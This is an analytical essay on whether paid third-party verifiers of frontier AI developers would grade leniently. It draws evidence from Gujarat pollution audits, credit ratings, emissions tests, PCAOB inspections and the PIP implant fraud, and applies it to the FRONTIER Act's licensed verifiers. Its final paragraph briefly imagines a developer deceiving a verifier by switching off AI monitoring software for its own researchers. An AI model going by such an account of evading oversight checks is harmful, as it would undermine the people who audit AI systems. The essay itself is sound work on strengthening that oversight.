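Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) argue in *Both eyes open* that paying verifiers a bounty for each violation they find would fail as a remedy for lenient grading. They use a model in which AI companies race to market and can go faster by neglecting safety.

In the model, auditors first choose whether to be strict or lax. A strict auditor pays for better tools and catches 60 percent of unsafe companies in the main example, while a lax one catches none. Companies see which kind they face before choosing how to behave. Some are always safe, some always unsafe, and some safe only when the auditor is strict. A strict auditor slows down any unsafe company it catches, which gives that company's rival a better chance of winning the race.

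The government wants auditors to be strict but can't tell directly which ones are. A flat payment wouldn't encourage strictness, because lax auditors would collect it too. Bova and colleagues therefore compare two other schemes. One pays a bounty for each violation caught. The other, which they call a *vigilant incentive*, pays every auditor but takes the money back if the government later discovers a violation the auditor missed.

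In the main example, strictness costs an auditor 1 unit of money and the bounty or payment is 1.2 units. The auditor's profit is then as follows:

| Companies' behaviour | Strict, bounty | Lax, bounty | Strict, vigilant | Lax, vigilant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is strict | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row shows why the bounty fails. Companies behave well under a strict auditor, so it has no violations to catch and earns no bounty to cover what it paid for its tools. It then becomes lax, and the companies go back to cutting corners. With the vigilant payment, a strict auditor makes money by deterring violations, and a lax one loses its payment when the violations come to light.

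The model uses evolutionary game theory, in which auditors and companies occasionally try something new and tend to copy whoever is doing better, rather than working this out in advance. Bova and colleagues calculate how much time the market spends in each state over the long run. They focus on cases where society would prefer safe companies but the race rewards unsafe ones. In these cases, bounties left auditors lax and companies unsafe. Vigilant payments made many auditors strict, but not all, because auditors sometimes became complacent after companies had been safe for a while.

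Mixing bounties with vigilant payments is also risky. The benefit of the vigilant payments collapsed when bounties made up 20 percent of the incentives, although a 10 percent share did little harm. Bova and colleagues add that a reputation system can work like a bounty if auditors win trust and future contracts mainly by reporting violations. A regulator that rated verifiers would therefore need to give as much credit for a correct clean report as for a correct critical one.

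The vigilant scheme resembles the FRONTIER Act's rule that an IVO loses its licence if models it verified turn out to fall short. Both depend on someone other than the verifier discovering the shortfall. Bova and colleagues say the vigilant scheme would require the government to know a lot about the latest AI systems and monitor companies itself, so the shortage of expertise among officials would still be a problem.

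The model also matches companies with auditors instead of letting companies choose, and it excludes collusion, so it leaves out the problem that most worries critics of hired auditors. Bova and colleagues expect that in a real market companies would pay more to auditors likely to judge them favourably. A strict auditor would then lose clients as well as having to pay for better tools, and the government's payment would have to cover both. If a strict report cost the auditor $20 million in future business, a payment that covered only its tools would achieve little.

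Bova and colleagues' main results assume 50 AI companies and 50 auditors. With only about 10 AI companies, which is still more than there are at the frontier, behaviour became more erratic and fewer auditors were strict where strictness was needed. They concluded that auditing might then no longer be enough to protect society.

Bounties might also work better than they do in the model if companies couldn't tell how strict their auditor was. An unsafe company would then sometimes get a strict auditor unexpectedly, and the auditor would have problems to catch. It is hard to keep companies from knowing this when they choose their own auditors, because they will try to find out how strict each one is before hiring it.

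Despite these limits, Bova and colleagues prefer private auditors to a government regulator working alone. In their model, a regulator with the same detection rate deters more unsafe behaviour, but it also slows companies down where society would rather let them take risks. Private auditors slow companies less in those cases because they stop investing when strictness isn't profitable. However, Bova and colleagues find that excessive regulation no longer matters much once the harm to outsiders is large enough. Their case for private auditors is therefore weakest for catastrophic risks, which AI audits are mainly supposed to address.

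### When the incentive is weak

A hired verifier has less reason to be lenient when the people who read its report would suffer from a mistake. These readers can refuse to deal with a company whose verifier they distrust, so the company gains by hiring a strict one. Simunic and Stein observe that companies often replace a local accountant with a well-known national firm when they first sell shares to the public. They suggest that this may be rational, because a respected auditor makes the accounts more believable to investors.

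AI developers are in a similar position on some questions. A hospital that uses a model to summarise patients' records wants to know whether it makes mistakes or leaks data, and a developer with a report from a strict auditor might win the contract. But the hospital has much less reason to care whether the same model could help someone in another country make a pathogen. The victims would not have read the report, and they would not be customers who could take their business elsewhere. Customers might even prefer a lenient report if a strict one would delay the model or restrict what it could do.

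In a variant of their model, Bova and colleagues found that good auditing became considerably more valuable when harm to outsiders was as large as 20 percent of society's benefit from getting the new AI early. Auditing is thus most useful against harm that customers give developers the least reason to prevent.

Verifiers also have less reason to be lenient when their mistakes are discovered quickly. If a verifier reports that a chatbot's safeguards are hard to get around, thousands of users may test that claim within days of release, and a verifier that was repeatedly wrong would soon get a bad reputation. The agent attacks of 2026 suggest that poor control of AI agents can also be discovered fairly soon, at least when the agents damage someone else's computers.

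Mistakes about rare disasters can stay hidden for much longer. Suppose a weakness that a verifier overlooked has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a disaster, and investigators would trace half such disasters to the verifier's mistake. Over four years, the chance of exposure is about 2 percent, the same as in the repeat-business example, where leniency was profitable. Four years is a generous assumption, because developers replace their models within months, and an undetected weakness may disappear with the model. An insurer would have to pay for a disaster even if nobody could prove that its inspection was careless, although developers might shop for lenient insurers too.

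The third protection is having many small clients, but frontier AI has very few clients of any size. A specialist auditor with five equally valuable developers as clients would profit from favouring one of them until the chance of exposure reached 20 percent. A 15 percent limit on income from any one client would require seven clients, which would lower that threshold only to about 14 percent.

A large general firm such as Accenture has thousands of other clients and could lose far more in a scandal than its AI work is worth. That should make it more careful, if the people running the audit consider the whole firm's interests. But the head of a unit whose largest client is an AI developer may lose his bonus if that client leaves, while a scandal years later would mostly hurt other people in the firm.

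## How much leniency has been measured in other industries

The theory explains why hired verifiers might be lenient, but not how lenient they are. To measure that, researchers need to compare a verifier's report with something else, such as a second measurement of the same thing. They have done this, more or less directly, for factory pollution, corporate bonds and car exhausts. The strongest evidence comes from the Gujarat experiment, which changed auditors' incentives at some factories but not others.

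### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons and samples the wastewater and chimney gases. The auditor then sends a report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

The system's rules included safeguards much like those now proposed for AI. The regulator certified audit teams and had to recertify them every two years. A team could audit at most 15 factories a year, a firm could keep the same client for at most three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report. But hardly anyone checked the auditors' work, and the regulator considered the reports too inaccurate to use for enforcement. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly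 $480) for an audit, while Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile factory would cost about 40,000. Many auditors were presumably saving money by not taking all the samples.

The researchers and the regulator tried a different system in 2009 and 2010. They randomly chose 233 of 473 factories for it and left the other 240 under the old rules.

| | Old system | New system |
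|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | A random draw |
| Who paid | The factory | A central fund |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Backchecks that auditors knew about | None | 20 percent of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year |

A *backcheck* is an unannounced second measurement by another party. In Gujarat, staff from engineering colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places as the auditor, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

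Towards the end of the experiment, the researchers also ordered backchecks at some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. For soot and dust in chimney gases, auditors had reported 93 percent of factories as within the legal limit, including 73 percent just below it (75 to 100 percent of the limit). In the backchecks, 59 percent of factories were above the limit and only 19 percent were just below it.

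Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as compliant. About 44 percent of readings were actually above the limits, so the auditors hid roughly two violations in three. They also overstated pollution at some very clean factories, which did not help those clients. Duflo and colleagues suggest that reporting an unremarkable figure was cheaper than measuring a very low one.

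Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report a violation as compliant, which left about 5 percent of readings falsely reported. The factories' pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely readings varied between factories. That average depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the top 1 percent of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11, though they had good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

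Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This makes sense because the regulator threatened to close a factory, or cut off its power, in less than 10 percent of cases where pollution was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 percent where it was over ten times the limit. Accurate audits made factories cleaner mainly where the owners had a serious penalty to fear. An honest report on an AI developer might similarly achieve little under section 5 of the FRONTIER Act, which lets the developer decline to make the recommended corrections.

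### The same auditors under both systems

Some firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when it was working under the new rules, so the new system didn't get better results simply by attracting better auditors. The firm had the same certificate and presumably much the same staff and equipment under both systems, so a lack of skill can't explain its leniency under the old rules, and more training would probably not have helped much.

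This comparison is less conclusive when it accounts for each factory's actual pollution, as measured by the backchecks. The same firms still understated pollution less under the new system, but a difference that large could have arisen by chance about 12 percent of the time. The evidence for all auditors together is much stronger.

Duflo and colleagues tested random assignment, central payment, backchecks and pay for accuracy as a single package, so the experiment doesn't show which part made auditors more honest. They had too few factories to test each part separately, and they expected the parts to depend on one another. Without backchecks, an auditor could accept a higher fee and still invent the readings. Random assignment alone wouldn't stop a factory from bribing its auditor. With backchecks alone, auditors would still want a reputation for leniency, because factories would still hire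 them.

So the Gujarat results don't show that a common fund for AI audits would work if developers still chose their auditors, or that assigning auditors by lottery would work if nobody rechecked their findings.

Pay for accuracy began a year after the other changes, which provides some weaker evidence about its effect. The pollution that auditors reported fell during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the new pay began. Something else could have changed at the same time, but the size and timing of the jump suggest that the money mattered. This is encouraging for proposals to reward assigned AI auditors for accuracy, and for Weil's idea that a verifier does better work when its own money is at stake. However, an AI insurer might not face a claim for many years after careless work, while auditors in Gujarat lost pay on that year's audits.

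The researchers tentatively estimate the cost of the reform at $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300, but these figures depend on strong assumptions. They also warn that the results might weaken over a longer period, for instance if the people doing the backchecks began to collude with the auditors.

### Credit ratings before and after issuers paid

Gujarat's auditors were mostly obscure firms selling a cheap service that nobody trusted. If reputation can keep any hired verifier honest, it should do so for credit rating agencies, because a few famous firms dominate the business and investors can lose money when a rating is wrong. That makes the agencies a harder test for critics of hired verifiers.

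Before 2008, credit rating agencies gave high ratings to bonds backed by large bundles of American home loans, and many of these bonds lost much of their value when borrowers stopped paying. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) notes that Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Moody's later reached settlements with the US government over inflated ratings. However, we can't tell from the collapse alone how much of the error came from the agencies' wish to please issuers, since many people honestly misjudged the housing market.

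A study by Griffin and Tang, which Duflo and colleagues cite, comes closer to separating the two. It found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than its more business-oriented ratings team, and that the size of the gap predicted later downgrades. Ignorance alone would not explain why two teams in the same agency judged the same securities differently.

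Ordinary corporate bonds offer a cleaner comparison, because investors once paid the rating agencies. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) reports that the agencies began charging issuers instead in the early 1970s, at about the time cheap photocopying made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying. Moody's switched in 1970 and S&P in July 1974. For the four years in between, the same bond could have a Moody's rating paid for by its issuer and an S&P rating paid for by investors.

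*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) examined corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it rated the same bonds higher than S&P did. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase averaged about a fifth of a rating category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a whole category. This saved an issuer roughly a tenth of a percentage point in interest, or $51,000 a year at 1974 prices.

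Jiang and colleagues report that S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating, such as those with lower credit quality. A general change in S&P's methods would not easily explain this pattern.

But a higher rating is not necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) finds that after agencies began charging issuers, they became better and quicker at predicting defaults, relative to investor-paid agencies. On this view, S&P's earlier ratings may have been too low because it knew less. Becker and Milbourn point out that agencies consider a company's private information only when the company pays them, which would help explain why payment could make ratings more accurate.

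An agency might both learn more from a paying client and give that client the benefit of the doubt. The same trade-off could arise in AI if developers are more open with verifiers they hire, though giving verifiers a legal right of access would reduce it.

### Raters who work for investors

More recent comparisons point in the same direction as the 1974 change. Strobl and Xia, also cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared the ratings that an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency gave to the same companies. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. If that agency were simply more optimistic about all companies, the gap would not be expected to follow this pattern.

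Charging investors does not make a rater neutral, though. An investor who owns a bond may not want it downgraded, because it would lose value. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports that clients' positions biased the ratings its participants gave, but less so when a company's investors were more sophisticated.

This matters for proposals to have AI developers' business customers pay for audits. A hospital choosing between two models would want an honest report on each. If it had already spent two years building its record system around one of them, it might not want to pay for an audit that could find problems with that model.

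### What happened when Fitch grew

Becker and Milbourn studied whether competition made ratings better or worse. S&P and Moody's had long dominated the market, but a smaller agency, Fitch, expanded quickly from the late 1990s. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Between the first and second halves of the study period, its average share rose from 17 to 42 percent in real estate, but only from 12 to 15 percent in the main transport industries.

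S&P's and Moody's ratings rose where Fitch gained more ground. An increase of 14 percentage points in Fitch's share went with a one-step upgrade, such as from A− to A, for about one company in five. Comparing each company with itself over time, and allowing for changes in its finances, lowered the estimate to one in nine.

Ratings also became less informative. Companies that S&P rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies it rated as safe enough for cautious investors when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high. Those figures come from one version of the analysis, but when Fitch's share was high, the agencies' ratings also explained less of the difference in interest rates between bonds.

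Ratings shopping is an unlikely explanation, because S&P and Moody's rate almost every corporate bond sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays. An issuer therefore can't hide an unwelcome rating by refusing to buy it. Becker and Milbourn think competition gave agencies less reason to protect their reputations, because it reduced the future profits they could expect from a good one. In the two-period model of Bolton and colleagues, lower fees exactly offset this effect, but they apparently did not in the corporate bond market.

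Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings would have risen anyway. Becker and Milbourn tested several versions of this objection and found, for example, that Fitch's share was unrelated to an industry's profits or its demand for debt, and that company accounts predicted defaults at least as well where Fitch's share was high. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examines the effect of Fitch's market share and contrasts their account with the view that agencies won't sacrifice their reputations to please issuers. Becker and Milbourn's finding therefore deserves less confidence than the Gujarat results, which rest on random assignment.

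Competition among raters has had mixed effects in other markets. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* finds that S&P and Moody's gave governments higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after another agency, DBRS, did. Becker and Milbourn themselves cite a study in which ratings of insurance companies improved when a second agency entered the market. Another study they cite found that competition had good effects among stock analysts, who are paid indirectly by investors and whose short-term forecasts can soon prove wrong.

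AI audits would resemble corporate bond ratings more than stock forecasts, because the company under review would pay and serious mistakes might take years to emerge. That should worry supporters of licensed verification who expect competition to raise standards.

### Evidence that reputation worked

Rating agencies have traditionally argued that no single fee is worth risking investors' trust in all their ratings. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* describes this argument but adds that several studies have found that the payment model affects the average level of ratings.

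There is good evidence for the reputation defence in some periods. Becker and Milbourn report that Covitz and Harrison found strong signs that concern for reputation outweighed conflicts of interest at Moody's and S&P between 1997 and 2002. Fitch had only begun to grow in many industries then, so this finding does not contradict Becker and Milbourn's own. They conclude that reputation seems to work best when competition is modest.

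The leniency measured in corporate bond ratings is also much smaller than in Gujarat. An extra fifth of a rating category is worth money to an issuer, but it would rarely make a failing company look safe. Corporate bond issuers also publish extensive accounts, so outsiders can notice an absurd rating. Issuers of mortgage securities, by contrast, could withhold the information an uninvited agency would need. Most of what an AI verifier examines is similarly private, so corporate bond ratings may understate how lenient AI verifiers would be.

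### Car emissions tests

Many American states require cars to pass a regular emissions test. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts*, counted 27 states that use competing private firms for the testing and 11 that run their own stations. A private garage breaks the law if it knowingly passes a car that should fail, but it also pleases a customer who may return for repairs.

In New York, the state fixes the price of a vehicle test at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't attract drivers by charging less. But they can earn much more by servicing and repairing a loyal customer's car. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) cites an estimate of more than $2,200 a year for this work on a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, with typical gross margins of 50 percent. It also found that drivers were 11 percent less likely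 to return to a garage the following year if it had failed their car.

The price of the test is trivial compared with this other business, so fixing that price does not remove the incentive to be lenient. A consultancy that audited an AI developer for a fixed fee while hoping to sell it other services would have a similar reason to avoid offending the developer.

Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million tests from 2007 to 2010 at 11,423 stations. They examined whether stations with more rivals nearby passed more cars, controlling for each car's model, age and mileage, and for the area and year of the test. Each additional rival within a fifth of a mile raised the pass rate by 0.09 percentage points. Since 93 percent of cars passed, 100,000 tests would produce about 7,000 failures, and one more rival would turn about 90 of them into passes.

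Unlike the researchers in Gujarat, they could not measure the same cars again, so they had to rule out that stations with many neighbours tested cleaner cars. Some stations belonged to organisations such as police departments and power companies and tested only their own vehicles. These stations were no more lenient when there were more other stations nearby, which is consistent with fear of losing customers being the cause of leniency elsewhere.

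The rules provided another check because they made test results easier to manipulate on older cars. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes shortly before a test, but this also resets several indicators that become ready again only after a good deal of driving. The state allowed two unready indicators on cars from 2000 or earlier and only one on newer cars. Competition increased pass rates significantly more for the older cars. New stations also responded to competition with more leniency than established ones, probably because they had few regular customers.

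These results measure how much leniency each extra competitor adds, but total leniency may be far larger. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier studies from California, Mexico and New York, which estimate that garages fraudulently passed 20 to 50 percent of the cars that should have failed. Pierce and Snyder found that when a state tightened its limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately. So many owners are unlikely to have repaired their cars in time.

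Chile began having private firms compete for the sole right to inspect vehicles in each local market, rather than for individual drivers. Barahona, Montero and Skorin, in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities*, found that stations there began to misreport results as soon as they faced competition for drivers. Giving each market to a single firm reduced approval rates and produced a lasting fall in emissions, without making the service worse.

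A government could copy this for AI by inviting verifiers to bid for a contract to audit every developer for several years. Bidding would help keep prices down, but the winner would still have little reason to improve its methods.

### Applying the results to AI

Verifiers in all these trades tended to favour the people whose business they wanted, including the investors who paid for some credit ratings. AI verifiers would probably do the same. The size of their bias is harder to predict, because it ranged from a fraction of a rating category among the credit agencies to hiding two out of three violations in Gujarat.

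AI verification shares some features with the worst cases. Deciding whether a safety plan is adequate takes far more judgment than reading a gas meter, and New York's garages were most lenient where they could most easily influence the result. A dangerous model would also mostly harm outsiders, just as a factory's pollution harms people downstream. But an evaluator such as METR has a public reputation to lose, and some of its readers are experts who can criticise its work, which makes it closer to Moody's than to an unknown pollution auditor.

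The leniency of AI verifiers can't be expressed as a percentage. In Gujarat, engineering colleges could backcheck the auditors' work because both groups agreed on what to measure and how. AI verifiers have not agreed on how to measure the safety of a whole company. If one team breaks through a developer's safeguards in two weeks and another team fails, the second team may have been lenient, less skilled or unlucky, or the developer may have changed the model in the meantime.

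Pollution readings vary by chance too, but Duflo and colleagues could compare more than 1,100 pairs of them, so most of the random errors cancelled out. Frontier AI has too few companies for that. Suppose a government hires a second verifier to repeat every audit, to find out whether the verifiers chosen by developers add a quarter of a point to the score. If each verifier's errors have a standard deviation of one point, as in the earlier shopping example, the government would need about 128 repeated audits to distinguish that bias clearly from chance. With five developers each audited once a year, that would take more than 25 years.

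The government could learn much faster by repeating narrow tests, such as checking whether a model refuses dangerous requests. That would catch a verifier that had invented its results, as many auditors apparently did in Gujarat, but not one that had been too generous in its broader judgments.

METR's disclosures about its own caution, and what evaluators have told Bauer-Kahan about theirs, show that AI evaluators feel some pressure, but not how much it changes their findings. To measure that, researchers would have to compare paid and unpaid evaluators on the same question, or the same evaluator under different terms, as in Gujarat.

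Anthropic's current arrangements might allow a rough version of this comparison, since the company pays Faculty while METR uses its own funds. If both tested the same safeguards on the same model and Faculty's findings were repeatedly more favourable, payment could be the reason, but so could differences in staff and methods. Both organisations also depend on Anthropic for access, so even identical findings would not prove that either was strict.

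## Whether licensing and independence rules keep hired verifiers honest

Gujarat certified its pollution auditors, capped their workload and made firms rotate them, but hardly anyone checked the auditors' work, and they hid most violations. Supporters of licensed AI verifiers can argue that those rules would have worked with proper supervision, but Weil doubts that a government can provide that supervision.

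### Supervision by sampling

Weil's doubt is partly about expertise, because a government that could judge the verifiers' technical work would need them less. It is also about independence, because the supervisor would have to stand up to powerful companies.

But a supervisor can recheck a sample of assessments instead of repeating them all, compare verifiers with one another, and punish mistakes heavily enough to make leniency unprofitable. Tax authorities work this way, examining a small share of returns.

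In the earlier repeat-business example, an honest failing grade cost the verifier $20 million in future profit, and being caught grading leniently cost it $500 million. Suppose the supervisor rechecks one report in five and catches half of the wrong passes it rechecks. A lenient verifier then has a 10 percent chance of being caught, so leniency costs it $50 million on average, more than the $20 million it would lose by grading honestly.

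The same checks would not deter a specialist firm worth only $50 million, because leniency would cost it only $5 million on average. The supervisor would have to recheck more than 80 percent of that firm's reports to make honesty more profitable than leniency. Sampling therefore saves a lot of work only when verifiers have a lot to lose.

Comparing verifiers can also partly make up for an official's lack of technical training. If one team gets past a developer's safeguards in two days and another finds nothing in six months, the official can see that something is wrong, but would still need an expert to judge whether the second team was careless or the flaw was obscure.

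So supervision takes less expertise than Weil claims, but it still takes some, and the experts would come from the same small group that developers and verifiers want to hire. Company audits are a good test of whether sampling works, because American regulators have inspected samples of auditors' work for more than 20 years.

### Company audits after Enron

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had failed to expose. Andersen had earned about as much from consulting for Enron as from auditing it. In 2002, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and required them to replace the partner in charge of each audit every five years. The Act also gave the choice of auditor to a committee of independent directors. The company still chooses and pays its auditor,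 but the managers whose figures are audited no longer officially make the decision.

Congress also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms. Each year it inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients, and it inspects most others at least once every three years. According to the PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures* (2026), inspectors choose some audits at random and others because they look risky, and the firm can't influence the choice. They read the auditor's working papers, interview the staff, and check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion when it signed. If they conclude it had not, the PCAOB describes the audit in Part I.A of a public report.

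In August 2026 the board published its results for the six largest firms. The table gives the share of inspected audits with Part I.A deficiencies, as reported in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| Ernst & Young | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
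| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

These figures probably overstate the faults in a typical audit, because inspectors look for risky audits. A deficiency also doesn't mean the company's accounts were wrong, and inspectors often can't tell whether they were, because they have no direct access to the company's books. NACD, an association of company directors, cites an analysis by the auditors' trade body of 4,668 inspected audits from 2009 to 2022. Inspectors found about 31 percent of them deficient, but less than 1 percent led to a major correction of the accounts.

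The trade body takes this as evidence that the audits were nearly always right. The record also shows that a supervisor need not wait for disasters. The PCAOB had 1,451 cases over 14 years because it asked whether auditors had enough evidence, compared with the 37 it would have had if it had judged them only by major corrections. A supervisor of AI verifiers could likewise ask whether an IVO had tested a safeguard before approving it, which is much easier to answer than whether the developer is safe.

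### What the inspections changed

There is decent evidence that inspections make auditors work harder. In *The Impact of the PCAOB Individual Engagement Inspection Process*, Aobdia found that audit firms put more effort into an audit after inspectors had criticised it. They also put more effort into uninspected audits if the same office or partner had been criticised elsewhere. Supporters of sampling would hope for this effect, because it means that checking one audit can increase the effort put into others.

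Clients were also more likely to change auditors after a criticism. Some may have wanted a better auditor. Others may have left because their auditor had become stricter and was asking more questions, and those departures would undo some of the criticism's benefit.

Investors reacted more strongly to companies' earnings announcements after public oversight of auditors began, which suggests that they found the figures more believable.

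Auditors also respond to inspections they expect. Large audit firms run internal inspections, which are often predictable. Aobdia and Petacchi, in *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, found that audit teams concentrated their effort on the audits that were later selected and cut back after a good rating. The accounts improved somewhat in the inspection year. But if an IVO knew which of its reports the government would recheck, officials might see only its best work.

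Audits of brokerage firms remain much worse. PCAOB staff found faults in 66 percent of those they inspected in 2025, down from more than 75 percent a year earlier, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). That figure isn't directly comparable with the rates in the table. The board began inspecting these auditors only in 2011 and still does so under a temporary programme, but much poor work remains after more than a decade of inspections.

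The PCAOB has advantages that a supervisor of AI verifiers would lack. It can hire from a profession with many thousands of experienced auditors, and long-established standards specify what evidence an auditor needs. It also has many audits to sample, and in 2025 it inspected 64 at each of the Big Four (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC). An IVO with two clients might write four reports a year, so one bad report would raise its deficiency rate from zero to 25 percent.

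### Pressure on the inspectors

The Big Four's combined deficiency rate fell from 20 percent in 2024 to 8 percent in 2025. Ernst & Young credits its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) suggests that the inspectors may have become more lenient. Its calculations put the rate at 14 to 17 percent had the existing trend continued, and the odds of so large a fall happening by chance at about 1 in 14,000.

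Audit firms see drafts of the board's reports on them and can ask for changes. The four reports have dates spread over nine weeks, whereas a year earlier all four had the same date. The article suggests that some firms may have persuaded the board to remove findings its staff had proposed, but describes this as speculation. Outsiders can't check because the law keeps the drafts secret.

Older figures give some support to the suspicion. The Big Four's rate was 12 percent in 2020, 16 percent in 2021, and 26 percent in both 2022 and 2023, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). Erica Williams became chair at the start of 2022 and left in July 2025, so the rate may partly measure how strict the inspectors were. But it began to fall in 2024, while she was still chair, and the pandemic disrupted audits in the earlier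 years.

The PCAOB's political weakness is better documented than any softening of its findings. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2025 that would have abolished the board, but the Senate removed the provision. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, then removed four of the board's five members, according to Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. The board's 2026 budget cut spending by 9 percent to $362.1 million and members' pay by about half, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders’ Pay, Cut Budget 9%* (2025). The board has approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needed SEC approval in late November, according to Umesh's *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (2026).

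Enforcement has also weakened. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that the PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51, and that its fines fell by half to about $17.6 million. The board has also proposed dropping a rule that the largest firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*.

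The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspectors to focus on firms' systems of quality control and spend less time on "a handful of audits in isolation," CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections* reports. Good systems produce better audits, but a firm can have impressive procedures that its staff ignore, and reviewing individual audits is the part of the board's work that most resembles a backcheck. Criticisms of a firm's quality controls also stay secret if the firm fixes them within 12 months, so the shift could leave the public with less information.

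The PCAOB's record thus counts against Weil on expertise but supports him on independence. The FRONTIER Act would give its supervisor, the Under Secretary, less protection than Congress gave the PCAOB. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint this official, who would work in a department that answers to the president. The bill also exempts assessment reports from freedom-of-information requests, although developers would have to publish redacted versions. If the Under Secretary became too friendly with IVOs or developers, outsiders would struggle to prove it.

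### Credit rating agencies after 2008

Before 2008 the SEC officially recognised the main rating agencies but had little power over them. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created an office in the SEC to examine every recognised agency each year and publish a summary of its findings. The act also required rating agencies to keep their sales staff out of rating decisions, publish figures on how their ratings had performed, and review the past work of any analyst who left to join a company he had rated. Congress also told federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules, so that fewer investors would have to rely on ratings.

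Issuers still choose and pay the credit rating agencies. The Senate had voted for a board that would assign an agency to each new complex security, but the final Dodd-Frank Act only required the SEC to study the idea. The SEC published its study in 2012 and has not set up an assignment system.

Regulators have since caught some lenient ratings. In 2015 Standard & Poor's agreed to pay about $77 million to the SEC and two states over its ratings of bonds backed by commercial property loans. The SEC said the agency had loosened its method in 2011 to win business and misled investors about the change. The agency also had to stop rating the main type of these bonds for a year. In 2022 it paid another $20 million because its sales staff had pressured analysts over a mortgage bond in 2017. The agency had reported that case itself, which suggests that the rules on sales staff had some effect.

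These cases are a mixed result for independence rules. Both happened after Congress tightened the rules, at one of the most closely watched firms in finance. The first took more than three years to punish, and an AI model would be obsolete by then. We also can't tell from enforcement cases how much leniency the SEC missed, and the SEC has no equivalent of Gujarat's backchecks.

### The PIP breast implants

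In the European Union, private certifiers decide whether riskier medical devices can go on sale. Governments license the certifiers, and manufacturers choose and pay them. The FRONTIER Act proposes a similar system for AI. The EU system failed badly in the case of the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP).

PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a large German inspection company, to certify its silicone breast implants. TÜV Rheinland examined PIP's quality system and the implants' design documents. It visited PIP's premises eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. During those years it did not inspect PIP's business records or have the implants tested.

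The documents described an approved medical gel, but PIP was filling most of its implants with cheaper industrial silicone. Staff hid the evidence before visits. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had PIP implants.

TÜV Rheinland is right that PIP deceived it, but a verifier should be able to catch a client that lies. A patient who sued in Germany argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved gel. An AI developer could similarly deceive an IVO by demonstrating monitoring software that it switches off for its own researchers. The FRONTIER Act gives IVOs much wider access than TÜV Rheinland used, including to records, staff and systems, but section 5 grants this access "upon request" and does not require surprise checks.

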